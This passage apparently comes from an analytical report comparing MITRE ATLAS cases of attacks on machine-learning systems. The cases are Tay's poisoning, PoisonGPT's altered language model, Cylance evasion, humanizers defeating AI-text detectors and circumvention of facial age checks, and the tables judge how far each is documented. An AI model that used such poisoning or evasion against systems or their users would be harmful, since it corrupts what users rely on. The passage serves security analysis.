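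Tay matters for the evidence because MITRE labels integrity erosion as Realized, and Tay is a real incident filed under that technique. Several other cases with the same label describe harm that might have followed:

| Case in ATLAS | Type | MITRE's reason for listing integrity erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Incident | The chatbot repeated abusive language to other users |
| Clearview AI, a face-recognition company with a badly secured code repository | Incident | An intruder could have compromised future versions |
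| Copied machine-translation models | Exercise | Attacks can cause errors that harm a company's reputation and users' trust |
| PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers altered to give a false fact | Exercise | Users may lose trust in the application |

Tay, a chatbot that people poisoned in 2016, is the only one of these four cases in which an attacker made a deployed model worse. The Realized label may therefore be based in large part on that one case.

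### The cases side by side

In the table, "documented" means a source reports the event itself, and "inferred" means the event is a reasonable conclusion from other facts. The last column gives the main alternative to evasion as an explanation for lost trust or repair.

| Case | Crafted inputs caused errors | Errors recurred and someone noticed | Users or customers lost trust | Provider paid for repair | What else could explain the outcome |
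|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance, 2019 | Documented, at reported rates of 50% to about 90% | Notice documented; no documented criminal use | No documented customer loss | Documented within three days; cost unknown | Competition or management, for the later fall in value |
| OpenAI's text classifier, 2023 | Inferred; OpenAI warned of it | Poor accuracy documented, with or without attackers | Inferred | Withdrawn, not repaired | Low accuracy on ordinary text |
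| Turnitin's AI-text detector, 2023–2026 | Documented for similar detectors in the laboratory | Inferred from the market for humanizers | Documented; several universities switched it off | Documented feature against humanizers; cost unknown | False accusations, for the loss of customers |
| Facial age checks, 2025–2026 | Documented by users and a magazine's test | Getting round checks is common, but often without any classifier error | Documented, mostly over privacy and ordinary errors | Not established | Data leaks and mistakes about honest users |
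| Shanghai tax fraud, from 2018 | Documented | Recurrence inferred; discovery not described | No evidence | No repair recorded | Weak proof of identity, for the losses |
| Tay, 2016 | Documented, but by poisoning a chatbot | Documented within a day | Public backlash documented | Taken offline, not repaired | Microsoft's decision to let strangers train it |
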